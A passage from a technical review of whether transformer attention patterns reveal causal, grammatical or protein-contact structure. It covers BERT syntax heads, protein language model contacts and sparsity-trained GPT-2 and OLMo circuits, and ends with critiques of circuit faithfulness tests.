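where $p(y \mid x)$ is the true probability of $y$ given the past. The theorem assumes that no hidden variable creates a false link, that causes never act within a single time step, that the model sees far enough back, and that no effects happen to cancel. In practice, the researchers estimate the sensitivity with layer-wise relevance propagation, a relative of the gradient that divides a prediction among the inputs by working backwards through the network. They keep the three highest-scoring candidates for each variable and compute an F1 score against the true graph:

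| Simulated system | F1 from relevance |
|---|---|
| Linear | 0.95 |
| Four kinds of nonlinear system | 0.40 to 0.73 |
| Linear, with ten hidden variables | 0.60 |
| Random guessing, linear system | 0.05 |

On linear systems, the method found every true edge. It also added an average of 2.7 false edges per graph, because it had to select three causes even for variables that had fewer.

Raw attention scores did well only in the shallow models. Graphs from attention were much more accurate with one layer than with four, and they agreed better with the graphs from relevance. The researchers published this comparison as a chart, without exact scores. On nonlinear systems and long delays, relevance gave better graphs from the deeper models than from the one-layer models, so the deeper models had learned the structure even though attention revealed little of it with four layers.

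This supports the optimistic view for one-layer models and the sceptical view for four-layer models, which are still very shallow for language models. One layer of a deep model could still match the graph, as the first layer did in the work of Nichani and colleagues, but someone who doesn't already know the graph would have to work out which layer that is.

The success of relevance does not really depend on attention, because the theorem applies to any model that predicts well enough. A convolutional network, which has no attention, did about as well in many of the simulations. On two of three real datasets, a plain two-layer feed-forward network ranked the known edges better than a transformer did.

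### Turning a pattern into evidence

For a single edge, such as the one from "she" to "Mary", a few tests can separate an idle head from one that uses the name:

1. Put another word first. In "Yesterday Mary left because she", an idle head should move its weight to "Yesterday".
2. Compare the length of Mary's value vector, after the output matrix, with the lengths for other tokens.
3. Run the model on the same sentence with "Susan" and patch in only the value vector, keeping the weights fixed. Then patch in only the key. The first patch tests whether the head passes on the name, and the second whether the name affects where the head looks.
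4. Switch the head off, both on texts where it shows the pattern and on texts where it idles.

Replacing a token is a safer test of influence than deleting it. Deleting an attention sink increases the weight on every other token, which can make the sink look important even if it carries little information. Finding no change after switching off one head is also weak evidence that the head has no influence, because other heads may compensate, as they probably did in the "Aunt Sally" experiment of Kamath and colleagues.

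Gradients take less computation than patching and can cover every edge at once. In the time-series models, relevance scores correlated strongly with the effect of shifting each input by one standard deviation. But gradients can miss an edge that has nearly all the weight. When $a_{ij}$ is close to 1, the output $o_i$ is almost equal to $v_j$, so the derivative of the output with respect to the attention score, $a_{ij}(v_j - o_i)$, is close to zero. Moving the attention to another token could still change the output completely. Edges with the largest weights therefore most need a full intervention.

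## Does attention match known structure in language and proteins?

The time-series researchers could check attention against the true causes because they had simulated the data. Real sentences and proteins allow a similar check because their structure is known independently of any transformer. Linguists have marked the grammar of many thousands of sentences by hand, and structural biologists have measured the shapes of many thousands of proteins.

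### Heads that find grammatical links

A dependency tree describes a sentence by linking every word except the root to a single parent. In "The dog chased a cat", "dog" and "cat" depend on "chased" as its subject and direct object, while "the" and "a" depend on their nouns. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) looked for such links in a BERT model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. For each word, they took the other word with the largest attention weight as each head's prediction of the parent. They also scored the opposite direction, from parent to dependent. They tested the heads on sentences from the Wall Street Journal.

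Many links are easy to guess from word order alone. For example, an English article usually comes just before its noun. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each head with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, using the distance that worked best for each type of link.

| Type of link | Best head | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Article or other determiner and its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
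| Direct object and verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Passive auxiliary and verb ("was eaten") | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Noun and a noun that modifies it | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Subject and verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| All links together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Word order doesn't easily explain the attention head for direct objects. But the head for noun pairs isn't evidence of grammar, because the fixed-distance rule does equally well.

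With 144 heads and two directions to choose from, the best head could score well by luck. *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and colleagues, 2019) includes a control for this. In a larger BERT with 384 heads, the best head found 86.4% of direct objects, compared with 12.9% for the best head of a BERT with random weights, so luck evidently explains little of the result.

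Htut and colleagues also tried to recover whole trees. The largest weights don't necessarily form a tree, since two words can each attend most to the other. They therefore searched each head's pattern for the tree with the largest total weight. Even when they supplied the correct root, the best trees were not much better than linking each word to its neighbour.

The behaviour of Clark's direct-object head makes this failure less surprising. In that head, words that aren't nouns mostly attend to a separator token at the end of the text, an attention sink. Both studies ignored the separator when scoring heads, so the scores for those words depended on whatever small weights remained. A whole tree would therefore have to come from several heads.

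Clark and colleagues tested this by training a small classifier to combine all 144 heads. It found the right parent for 61% of words, and for 77% when the weight it gave each head could depend on the two words involved. A network given only the words and the distance between them reached 58%, and one that used attention from a BERT with mostly random weights reached 30%. The attention patterns therefore contain a good deal of information about grammar, though the classifier needed annotated sentences to extract it.

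All of this evidence is correlational. Neither study tested whether switching off the direct-object head makes BERT worse at predicting verbs or their objects. Htut and colleagues did retrain BERT on other tasks, but the results were unclear. Training it to judge whether sentences are grammatical barely changed the scores. Training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another raised the score for clauses that act as subjects from 48.1% to 63.0%. Every score for this type of link is a multiple of 1/27, so that gain is probably just four more correct links.

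### Sentences from artificial grammars

Human annotation also involves choices that a network need not follow. For example, one attention head in Clark's study consistently links the possessed noun to the "'s", whereas the annotators linked it to the word before the "'s". Artificial grammars avoid this problem because the rules that produce a sentence determine its structure.

*Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) explains that a context-free grammar consists of rules that replace hidden symbols with other hidden symbols or with visible ones. Suppose S becomes XY or YX, X becomes "ab" or "ba", and Y becomes "ab" or "bb". In the string "abba", the first pair could have come from X or Y. The second pair could only have come from X, so the first must have come from Y. The record of these replacements is a tree called the derivation.

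The standard way to find the derivation of a long string is dynamic programming, which lists the symbols that could have produced each short stretch and then combines neighbouring stretches into longer ones. A transformer could do this by storing the possible symbols for each pair of letters at the pair's last letter, then having the last letter of the second pair attend to the last letter of the first. The derivation links both pairs to S, which is not a token, so it has no edge between those two letters. An attention pattern can therefore match the steps of parsing without resembling the derivation tree.

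Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2023) reports such a match in GPT-style models that learned grammars generating ambiguous sentences of hundreds of tokens. The models' hidden states precisely captured the structure of the grammar, and their attention patterns resembled the way information moves in dynamic programming. BERT-style models learned very deeply nested grammars less well, so findings from studies of BERT may not apply to models that generate text.

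A resemblance between attention and known structure is again only a correlation. The task doesn't require that resemblance either, at least for bracket languages, which are simple context-free languages that a transformer can handle with uniform attention.

### Why touching amino acids vary together

A protein is a chain of amino acids, also called residues, which come in 20 common types. The chain folds, so residues far apart along it can end up next to each other. Researchers usually count two residues as a contact if they are within 8 ångströms (less than a millionth of a millimetre) of each other in the folded protein.

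Evolution leaves traces of these contacts. Suppose a positively charged residue at position 20 touches a negatively charged one at position 90. If a mutation makes position 20 negative, the two residues repel and the fold becomes less stable. A second mutation that makes position 90 positive can restore stability. Across thousands of related proteins, the two positions therefore tend to change together.

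The classical way to predict contacts is to align the sequences of related proteins and fit a Potts model, a statistical model with a separate term for every pair of positions. These terms help separate direct from indirect dependence. If position A touches B and B touches C, A and C also vary together, even if they don't touch. An attention weight can reflect a similar indirect effect in Rohekar's analysis.

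Covariation isn't always due to contact, because related proteins also share residues inherited from a common ancestor. After correcting for ancestry, *Phylogenetic Corrections and Higher-Order Sequence Statistics in Protein Families* (2025) found that a Potts model detected physical interactions better than MSA Transformer, a neural network that reads aligned sequences.

Protein language models usually learn by filling in hidden residues, with no information about the protein's shape. A residue's contacts help identify it, so we would expect some heads to attend to them.

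### Reading contacts from attention maps

In *BERTology Meets Biology*, Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020) checked whether attention in five protein models connects residues that are in contact. They measured what share of the attention weights above 0.3 did so. In each model's best head, the share was 44.5% to 63.2%, although only 1.3% of all residue pairs are in contact. These heads were in the deepest layers. Vig and colleagues call their analysis purely associative, and it doesn't measure how many contacts the heads missed.

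In *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners*, Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020) used attention to predict which residues are in contact in a protein's folded structure. Their main model, ESM-1b, has 650 million parameters and 660 heads. For each head, they averaged the attention weights in both directions between two residues, then subtracted the amount expected from each residue's overall attention given and received. A logistic regression combined the heads into one score per pair. Its training favoured zero weights for most heads.

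For a protein with $L$ residues, precision here means the share of the $L$ highest-scoring pairs that are real contacts, among pairs at least 24 positions apart. Rao and colleagues tested 14,842 proteins. Gremlin, a Potts-model program, was the rival method:

| Method | Proteins with known contacts used to set it up | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Gremlin, sequences from ESM-1b's training data | 0 | 31.3% |
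| Gremlin, larger set of alignments | 0 | 39.3% |
| ESM-1b, best single head | 20 | 29.3% |
| ESM-1b, average of the ten best heads | 20 | 38.5% |
| ESM-1b, regression on all heads | 1 | 39.2% |
| ESM-1b, regression on all heads | 20 | 41.1% |

The result with one protein is the most informative. A regression with one weight per head can't learn much about folding from a single example, so the contacts must already have been in the attention maps, and the labels mainly helped the regression find the right heads.

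In an earlier series of protein models, precision rose with depth, from 13.2% with six layers to 23.7% with 12 and 34.7% with 34. In the time-series models, greater depth had worsened the match. Labelled examples probably explain the difference, because they let the regression pick out a few informative heads from hundreds.

### Contacts without attention maps

The categorical Jacobian, which Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, ignores attention and measures how the model responds to mutations. It replaces the residue at position $i$ with each of the 19 alternatives in turn and records how the model's scores change everywhere else:

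$$J_{i,a',j,a} = z^{(i \to a')}_{j,a} - z_{j,a}.$$

Here $z_{j,a}$ is the model's score for amino acid $a$ at position $j$, and the superscript marks the score after position $i$ has changed to $a'$. Centring the numbers and then taking the square root of the sum of squared entries for each pair of positions gives one measure of influence per pair. The method requires no known contacts, but it takes 3,801 runs of the model for a protein of 200 residues, compared with one for reading attention.

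Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, compared the two methods on ESM-2, the successor to ESM-1b. One problem with earlier tests is that a model may have seen the test proteins, or close relatives, during training. Thorstenson removed such proteins, which left 29 for the main test, and used ten others to choose heads. The scores below are for the top $L/2$ pairs, so they aren't comparable with Rao's figures above:

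| Method | 200 ordinary test proteins | 29 proteins without close relatives in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten chosen heads | 76.2% | 45.9% |
| Best single head | 67.8% | 39.6% |
| Categorical Jacobian | 73.3% | 36.9% |

Both methods lost at least 30 points on the unfamiliar proteins. Some of the loss may be because these proteins are harder, but the drop suggests that earlier tests exaggerated how well these models infer contacts in new proteins. The choice of heads was essential, because averaging all 660 gave only 16.3% on the 29 proteins.

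Thorstenson concludes that the Jacobian reconstructs information already in the attention maps. But the comparison isn't quite even, because choosing the heads took labelled proteins and the Jacobian used none. The Jacobian also shows which residues the model's predictions depend on, and some of those may not touch. It could therefore describe the model more faithfully but predict contacts less accurately. Of the contacts predicted by either method, about 59% are predicted by both.

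The match may also depend on how the model was trained. In ProGen2-xlarge, which generates proteins from left to right, the best head reached only 19.3% on the ordinary test proteins, and a version of the Jacobian reached 5.6%. Thorstenson tested two left-to-right models, both from the same family, so it's uncertain whether reading direction is the cause.

### Concentrated and diffuse heads

If sparsity reveals structure, heads with concentrated attention should match grammar and protein contacts better than heads with diffuse attention. Studies of language models give this some support. Htut and colleagues cite a study by Voita and colleagues in which a translation model's most concentrated heads mostly attended to fixed relative positions, grammatical relations or rare words. Clark and colleagues found that the most diffuse heads, especially in BERT's first layer, gave no word more than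 about 10% of the weight, and their output was close to an average of the whole sentence.

But many of BERT's concentrated attention patterns are sinks. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention goes to the separator token, whatever the sentence. Gradients indicate that changing these weights has little effect on BERT's output. Selecting heads with low entropy therefore excludes those that average over all tokens, but doesn't distinguish heads that track grammar from sinks.

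For proteins, Thorstenson tried giving more weight to the chosen heads with lower entropy. This was not the best way to combine them for any of the 16 pairings of model and test set, while a plain average was best for eight. The test compares only heads that already predict contacts well, so it doesn't rule out using entropy to find such heads. Vig's results can't show whether that would work either, because a threshold of 0.3 excludes diffuse attention.

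### Switching off contact heads

The clearest intervention on contact heads is in *RumiFold*, where Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) trained small additions to Qwen3-8B, a general language model, to predict protein shapes. In the version trained only to fold, 39 heads closely matched the contact map, while no head came close without the additions.

Lu and colleagues then set the output of selected heads to zero and measured accuracy with lDDT, a score from 0 to 1 for how well predicted distances match the true ones. Removing the four heads that best matched contacts lowered lDDT from 0.836 to 0.677, while removing four random heads left it at 0.832 on average, so the contact heads help produce the fold. But when the researchers removed 32 or more heads, those that matched contacts worst mattered at least as much as those that matched best, so choosing heads by how well they match contacts finds some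 of the important ones but misses many others.

The main version of RumiFold also answers questions about proteins. Seven of its contact heads had originally matched repeated words in ordinary text. Zeroing these heads while the model read a question raised its average error on distances from 2.6 to 6.6 ångströms, but it still named the residue at a given position correctly 96% of the time. One would expect this kind of selective damage from removing part of a functional module. The result is weaker evidence about models like ESM-2, because RumiFold's training directly rewarded correct shapes.

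### Changing the letters

Batra and Keluskar (2026), in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, instead changed the input by renaming the amino acids consistently in every sequence of a protein family. For example, every A might become a W and every W a K. Positions that varied together still do, and a Potts model fitted to the renamed sequences predicts the same contacts. ESM-2 kept only 1.5% of its original contact predictions, averaged over nine proteins. When they exchanged only chemically similar amino acids, it kept 65.5%.

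These figures come from the categorical Jacobian, but ESM-2's built-in contact predictor, a regression on attention maps, also collapsed, to 2.8%. The number of changed letters doesn't explain the difference between the two kinds of renaming. In one protein, exchanging similar amino acids at 76 of 104 positions preserved 69.9% of the predictions, while random substitutions at the same positions preserved 1.3%.

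Batra and Keluskar correctly conclude that the models rely on the identities of amino acids and don't compute contacts purely from covariation. But this doesn't refute the claim by Zhang and colleagues that ESM-2 stores statistics about residues that evolve together. Those statistics could be of the form "a positive residue here goes with a negative one there", which is useless once the letters have changed. The Potts model is refitted to the renamed sequences, while ESM-2 keeps its old weights. The result for MSA Transformer, which kept 14.7%, is harder to dismiss because the model takes the renamed alignment as input and could in principle detect the covariation there.

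A contact prediction can also depend on residues outside the contact. Nainani, Reimer and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction*, studied two proteins in which ESM-2 fails to predict the contacts between two segments until a few residues near them become visible. In one protein, revealing two more residues raised the recovery of the contacts from 0.02 to 0.58. They used activation patching on learned features to trace the change to early features that detect short sequence patterns and later ones that recognise types of protein domain, the larger units that make up proteins. Blocking the early features weakened the later ones. An attention edge between two touching residues would not show this dependence on other residues or the features involved, even if it matched the contact map perfectly.

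## Does sparser attention give a language model simpler circuits?

Researchers can compare attention with parse trees from linguists or contact maps from biologists, but nobody has a correct circuit diagram for most of what a language model does. Draye and colleagues therefore retrain a model until it uses very few attention edges, then check whether its circuits have become smaller and easier to follow.

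In their simplest example, they trained two transformers to add two-digit numbers, each with four layers and one head per layer, and gave one of them a penalty on attention edges. Both learned to add correctly. The ordinary model spreads its attention so widely that its patterns don't show how it adds. In the first layer of the sparse model, each digit of the answer attends to the corresponding digits of the two numbers. In the second layer, it attends to the carry, but only if there is one.

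In 47 + 38 = 85, the model should compute the 8 from the 4, the 3 and the carry from 7 + 8. In 42 + 36 = 78, it should compute the 7 from the 4 and the 3, with no attention edge for a carry. The carry edge is present only when there is a carry, much as two billiard balls share an edge only when they collide, so the sparse attention pattern resembles a local causal graph of the sum.

This shows that the penalty can produce a readable algorithm. Draye and colleagues trained the two models separately, so the ordinary model may not have contained a hidden form of the same algorithm.

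### Retraining GPT-2 and OLMo

The language-model experiments start from pretrained weights, add SPARTAN's gates to the attention heads of GPT-2 and OLMo-7B, and continue training with a penalty on open gates and a target for the prediction error. Another training term rewards the sparse model for matching the original's next-token probabilities. The gates need no new weights, because the existing queries and keys determine how likely each gate is to open. Adding the gates disrupts the model at first, but it recovers within a few steps.

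This training can change all the weights in GPT-2. In OLMo, it uses LoRA, a method that needs fewer computing resources because it changes only small matrices added to the original weights.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Length of the training texts | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Prediction error of the original model | 3.48 | 2.24 |
| Target | 3.50 | 2.29 |
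| Prediction error after retraining | 3.501 | 2.287 |
| Attention edges still in use | 0.22% | 0.44% |

The prediction error is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The increases in error mean this probability is typically about 2% lower than before for GPT-2 and about 5% lower for OLMo. These losses are small, and OLMo also did about as well as before on a range of benchmarks.

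The 0.22% figure for GPT-2 is lower than any softmax pattern could reach. An attention table for 64 tokens has 4,096 cells, so 0.22% is about nine edges. Even a perfectly concentrated softmax head uses at least 64, one for each token. In a typical head of the sparse GPT-2, most tokens must therefore attend to no tokens.

This also explains why the attention sinks disappeared. A gated head can output zero by closing all its gates, so it doesn't have to attend to a sink when it has nothing useful to add. An edge to a sink also adds as much to the sparsity penalty as any other edge and does almost nothing for the prediction, so it should be among the first removed. The edges that remain after this training are therefore much more likely to affect the prediction than the strong edges in an ordinary heat map.

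### How researchers find a circuit in an ordinary model

Judging whether a circuit has become simpler requires a way to find circuits, and the standard methods come from work on ordinary models. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known example, a circuit in GPT-2 small. In the test sentences, Mary and John go to a store and John then gives a drink to somebody, whom the model should name as "Mary". This is called indirect object identification, and is the name task in which Chen and colleagues later found competing circuits. Performance is the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John", which averages 3.56.

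Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching. This is a form of activation patching that replaces a head's output only along a chosen route, such as the direct route to the model's output or to another head's query. They took the replacement from a sentence with the same wording but three unrelated names. They first found the heads with a large direct effect on the answer, then the heads that influenced those heads' queries, and so on.

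The main steps of the circuit are:

1. At the second "John", several heads detect that the name has occurred before and record where.
2. At the last token, four heads pick up this record and change the queries of the final heads, so that these avoid "John".
3. The final heads, called name movers, attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Attention patterns helped to identify what each head does. In the name movers, the attention weight on a name had a correlation above 0.81 with how strongly the head wrote that name to the output. But a name mover's attention pattern doesn't show why it avoids "John", and finding the heads responsible required interventions. The circuit also includes two induction heads that have the usual attention pattern, but their output mainly indicates the position of the first "John" rather than predicting the next word.

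The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads. When Wang and colleagues fixed all the other heads at their average activity, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference.

They then switched off all the name movers and found that the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over. Wang and colleagues added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. They suspect that the backup heads exist because of dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of the network.

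In their hardest test, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the two. The circuit and the model behaved alike when the heads were chosen at random or made up a whole class. When they searched for the heads whose removal made the two differ most, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. So the full model has ways of doing the task that the circuit doesn't include.

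Tracing a circuit by hand is slow, and several methods automate the search. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, compare the main ones:

| Method | How it chooses connections | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Patches one connection at a time, starting from the output, and deletes those with an effect below a threshold | Slow, and sensitive to the threshold and the order of deletion |
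| Edge attribution patching | Uses gradients to estimate the effects of all connections at once | The estimate can miss effects that are nonlinear or involve several connections together |
| Learned masks | Use gradient descent to learn which connections the model can do without | The result depends on chance and on the training settings |

All of these methods involve a trade-off between a circuit's size and how much it explains. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour.

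### Nine heads instead of 61

Draye and colleagues use a simpler ranking. They pair a prompt that the model continues correctly with a corrupted version that should change the answer. In the greater-than task, for instance, the prompt says that demonstrations lasted "from the year 1363 to 13", and the model should continue with a number above 63. The corrupted version replaces 1363 with 1301. They replace the activity of one head at a time with its activity on the corrupted prompt, and rank the heads by how much this weakens the model's preference for the right answer. They then keep the top $k$ heads and freeze the rest. The circuit is the smallest such set that preserves at least 90% of the preference. They do the same for attention edges.

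They tested GPT-2 on the greater-than task and the name task. They tested OLMo on longer versions of the name task and a docstring task, in which the model has to supply the name of an argument in a Python function's documentation. Both models also had to copy a string of letters from earlier in the prompt.

On a copying task, the sparse GPT-2 needed nine heads and the original needed 61. OLMo's sparse version also needed far fewer heads than its original to copy a longer string. In GPT-2's nine heads, each token attends to one earlier position, always the same distance back, which is how induction heads behave on a repeated string. A head that always attended that far back, whatever the letters were, would show the same pattern on this prompt. Telling the two apart would require testing strings of other lengths.

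On the other tasks, the circuits in the sparse models had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. The reduction in edges is less impressive than it looks, because the sparse models have far fewer edges in total, about 450 times fewer for GPT-2 and 230 times fewer for OLMo. The circuits shrank less than the models did, so each one takes up a larger share of the remaining edges. The comparison of heads is fairer, because retraining doesn't change the number of heads in a model, but the reduction in heads is smaller.

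Draye and colleagues also trained a cross-layer transcoder for each version of GPT-2, which replaces the feed-forward networks with features that are easier to interpret. For a given prompt, an attribution graph then shows how strongly each feature influences other features and the output. When a link in this graph connects features at different tokens, attention has to carry the influence, often through many heads at once. Draye and colleagues measured how much of each link passes through each attention edge by blocking that edge and computing how much of the link's influence remained.

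Across ten graphs, accounting for 90% of a link took 16.1 times fewer edges in the sparse model (they call them key–query pairs) and 3.4 times fewer heads. Closed gates also save computation, because their contribution is known in advance to be zero. The analysis of one graph took minutes instead of hours. (The zero is exact only because the method treats the attention weights as fixed, which ignores the small leak through the softmax denominator.)

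One of the prompts asks for the opposite of "large". In the sparse model, five edges in five late heads carry 80% of the influence from the features for "large" to the answer "small". All five run directly from the word "large" to the last token. In the original model, it takes more than forty heads to carry the same share. Features for "large" and "opposite" shape the keys of the five edges, while features for quoted or bracketed text at the last token shape the queries. Draye and colleagues point out that this agrees with what Kamath and colleagues found for a similar prompt in a model with ordinary attention, which is some evidence that the sparse model's solution isn't unique to it.

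### How the test affects the size of a circuit

The size of a circuit depends on the test as well as on the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the name circuit with small changes to the procedure:

- Freezing the connections outside the circuit, instead of the heads outside it, raised the median score from below 100% to well above it. A score above 100% means that the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the whole model does.
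- Replacing activity with that from another sentence, instead of an average, lowered the score.
- Freezing heads at every token position, instead of leaving them free at the positions where the circuit uses them, also lowered it.
- Computing a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gave a higher score than dividing the two averages.

The circuit's results also varied a great deal from sentence to sentence. It overshot on some and fell short on others, so part of the 87% comes from errors that cancel out.

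Even the correct circuit can depend on how we test whether a connection matters. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer whose weights a compiler had written from a known program. At each position, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are an "x". One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every text. This connection belongs to the circuit if we test it by setting it to zero, because the model then fails, but not if we replace its activity with that from another text, because nothing changes. Three automatic search methods recovered the correct circuit perfectly once the definition of "correct" matched the way they removed connections.

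The choice between zeros and averages matters here because Draye and colleagues tried both for every model and reported whichever gave the smaller circuits. The circuits of a dense model and its sparse version may therefore come from different tests. Setting heads to zero also probably disrupts the sparse model less, because many of its heads already output nothing on a given text. An ordinary head nearly always outputs something, and later layers may depend on the constant part of that output.

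Backup heads could also widen the gap. The ranking scores heads one at a time, so a head with a good substitute gets a low score even if the pair is essential. If the original model has more of this redundancy, the ranking will order its heads less well, and it will take more of them to reach 90%. Wang's circuit keeps 87% of the logit difference on the name task with 26 heads, which suggests how much a careful search can matter. The ratio of 61 to nine therefore measures how much easier the sparse model is for a simple method, and the smallest possible circuits in the two models might be closer in size.

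None of this is likely to explain the whole difference, because the sparse models had smaller circuits on every task under the main procedure, and the attribution graphs don't use the ranking at all. A different kind of training also provides some support. In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, small models trained on children's stories developed more localised circuits when a rule let only the strongest neurons and attention units stay active during training.

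### Was the structure revealed or created?

Training for sparsity may remove attention edges that the original model was using and reroute their work through other parts of the network. The sparse model therefore doesn't necessarily show what the original was doing. Barez and colleagues, who include Draye, suggest that many attention patterns may be redundant noise, but removing them through training doesn't establish this.

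Retraining gave GPT-2 ample opportunity to change its algorithm. It ran for 1.2 million steps with 256 sequences of 64 tokens per step, or about 20 billion tokens, and every weight could change. The target for the prediction error doesn't prevent such a change, since two models can predict equally well with different algorithms, as the two addition models and the bracket models of Wen and colleagues did. Requiring the sparse model to match the original's output probabilities makes a change in behaviour less likely, but it doesn't restrict how the model computes those probabilities.

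Draye and colleagues present sparsity as a tool for exposing the minimal backbone beneath a model's behaviour, which would mean that the backbone was already there. They also write that the penalty lets a trained model reorganise its connections into a more selective pattern, which would mean that at least part of the structure is new. The circuit sizes are consistent with either description.

Counting the heads that the two circuits share wouldn't decide the matter. On the copying task, the original circuit contains 61 of GPT-2's 144 heads, or 42%. The sparse circuit has nine heads, and nine heads chosen at random would include about four from the original circuit on average. A shared head could also have changed its function.

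A better comparison would transfer the sparse model's edges to the original model without any retraining. Because one model started from the other's weights, each head has an obvious counterpart. For a given sentence, one could record which gates are open in the sparse model, keep only those edges in the original, and replace what the other edges contribute with its average. Using the average matters, since later layers may rely on the constant part. There are three outcomes to look for:

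- If the original still answers correctly, and does much better than with an equal number of random edges or of its own largest weights, the sparse model has revealed a route that the original was already able to use.
- If the original fails, but succeeds with a different small set of edges, retraining has replaced one sparse solution with another.
- If no small set works, the original's computation really was spread out, and the simplicity is a product of the penalty.

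Success would not show that the original model normally depends on that route, which could be a backup. One would also have to remove those edges from the original model to see whether its answer changes. The next test would be to replace the edges' activity with activity from a sentence with other names, to see whether both models switch to the same new name.

Comparing the models' mistakes would take less work. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated "Mary", so that both names occurred twice, GPT-2 preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. An extra "John" had no such effect. A sparse model that detects repeated names in the same way should fail on the same sentences. Shared mistakes would be only moderate evidence that the algorithm is unchanged, since retraining rewards similar outputs, but clearly different mistakes would be strong evidence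 that it changed.

Comparing several retrained copies of one original would also help. If they all ended up with the same circuit, and copies of a differently initialised GPT-2 ended up with another, the original must have determined the result. If copies of the same original differed, much of the structure would come from random variation in retraining. Draye and colleagues leave open whether a model trained with the penalty from the beginning would have different or simpler circuits.

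### Cheap edges and long routes

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the structure is new. A sparse model that works as well as the original could replace it, and we would then study the sparse model's circuits. But we'd still need to know whether its edges show which words depend on which.

Draye and colleagues use a weaker penalty than the one in SPARTAN. They add up the edges in each layer separately, while SPARTAN counts every path through the layers. Suppose ten words each need information from ten earlier words. Reading it directly takes 100 edges and creates 100 paths. If one unrelated token instead collects the information in one layer and passes it on in the next, that takes only 20 edges but creates 120 paths, 100 of them through the collecting token.

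A penalty on edges therefore favours the relay, while a penalty on paths favours the direct design. A relay has limits, since one vector has to hold everything that passes through it. But if a model does use one, its attention pattern would be very sparse and would connect every word to an unrelated token. In the example about "large", the strongest edges happen to be direct.

The short texts are another limitation. GPT-2 was trained on passages of 64 tokens, about a few sentences, and OLMo on passages of 512. Short passages give a head fewer tokens to attend to and exclude tasks that depend on evidence scattered over many pages. Draye and colleagues acknowledge that tasks requiring very dense or long-range attention still need fuller study.

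### A small circuit need not be a separate module

The 90% criterion tests only whether a circuit is sufficient for a task. It doesn't test whether removing the circuit would leave other tasks intact, as it should if the circuit were a functional module. Barez and colleagues propose a measure of this, which they call specificity:

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{|s(S,B)|}{\sum_{B'} |s(S,B')|}.$$

Here $s(S,B)$ is the change in performance on task $B$ when we intervene on the components $S$, and the sum runs over the circuit's own task and a set of control tasks. Suppose that disabling a name circuit lowers performance on the name task by 0.9, on copying by 0.6, on greater-than by 0.2 and on closing quotation marks by 0.1. The specificity is then 0.9/1.8, or 0.5. A perfectly separate module would score 1, and a circuit that mattered equally to all four tasks would score 0.25. The score depends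 on the choice of control tasks, so a circuit can look specific because the controls leave out other tasks it affects.

The circuits in the sparse GPT-2 and OLMo have not been through such a test, and one result counts against treating them as modules. The circuit sizes above come from ranking components separately for each sentence. When Draye and colleagues averaged the rankings over many sentences of the same task, the sparse models still usually had smaller circuits. On the greater-than task, however, the sparse GPT-2 needed more heads than the original. The researchers suspect it uses different circuits for different examples. If so, it has no single small module for comparing years, even though it needs few heads for any one comparison.

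Evidence on how much circuits overlap in ordinary models is also thin. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied how seven language models close one, two, three or four brackets at the end of a line of code. For every head, they measured how often its direct contribution to the output favoured the right number of brackets over the other three. These are the numbers of heads that were right at least 70% of the time:

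| Model | Heads in total | On one sub-task | On two | On three | On all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 38 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 2-7B | 1,024 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 1,024 | 27 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

Most of these heads are accurate on only one sub-task, but many of them may simply promote the same tokens whatever the text. A head that always promoted three brackets would score 100% on one sub-task and zero on the others, and Rai and colleagues found that most components do promote tokens indiscriminately. The heads that are accurate on several sub-tasks must be responding to the text. The best of them, in CodeLlama, was right almost every time on all four, while the whole model averaged 96%. It attended mainly to the first function name in the line, whereas a less reliable head shown for comparison spread its attention over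 many tokens, with the most on the first.

Rai and colleagues then amplified the most reliable heads and neurons by a factor of up to two. Accuracy on the bracket tasks rose from zero to around 100% in some models, and performance on a general coding test didn't fall. This is what one would expect if these components mattered mainly for brackets. But amplifying a component differs from removing it, and all four sub-tasks are versions of one task, so the table can't show how much the circuits for unrelated tasks overlap.

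A circuit found on one task also describes only what its parts do on that task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) note in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* that earlier work showed a component can have different functions on different kinds of input. They therefore start from a single weight instead of a task, and search the whole training distribution for inputs on which removing that weight changes the model's predictions. Nobody appears to have done the same for the remaining edges of an attention-sparse model. Such a search could show whether the five heads that turn "large" into "small" do anything else.

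## Do sparse attention functions and fast architectures show structure?

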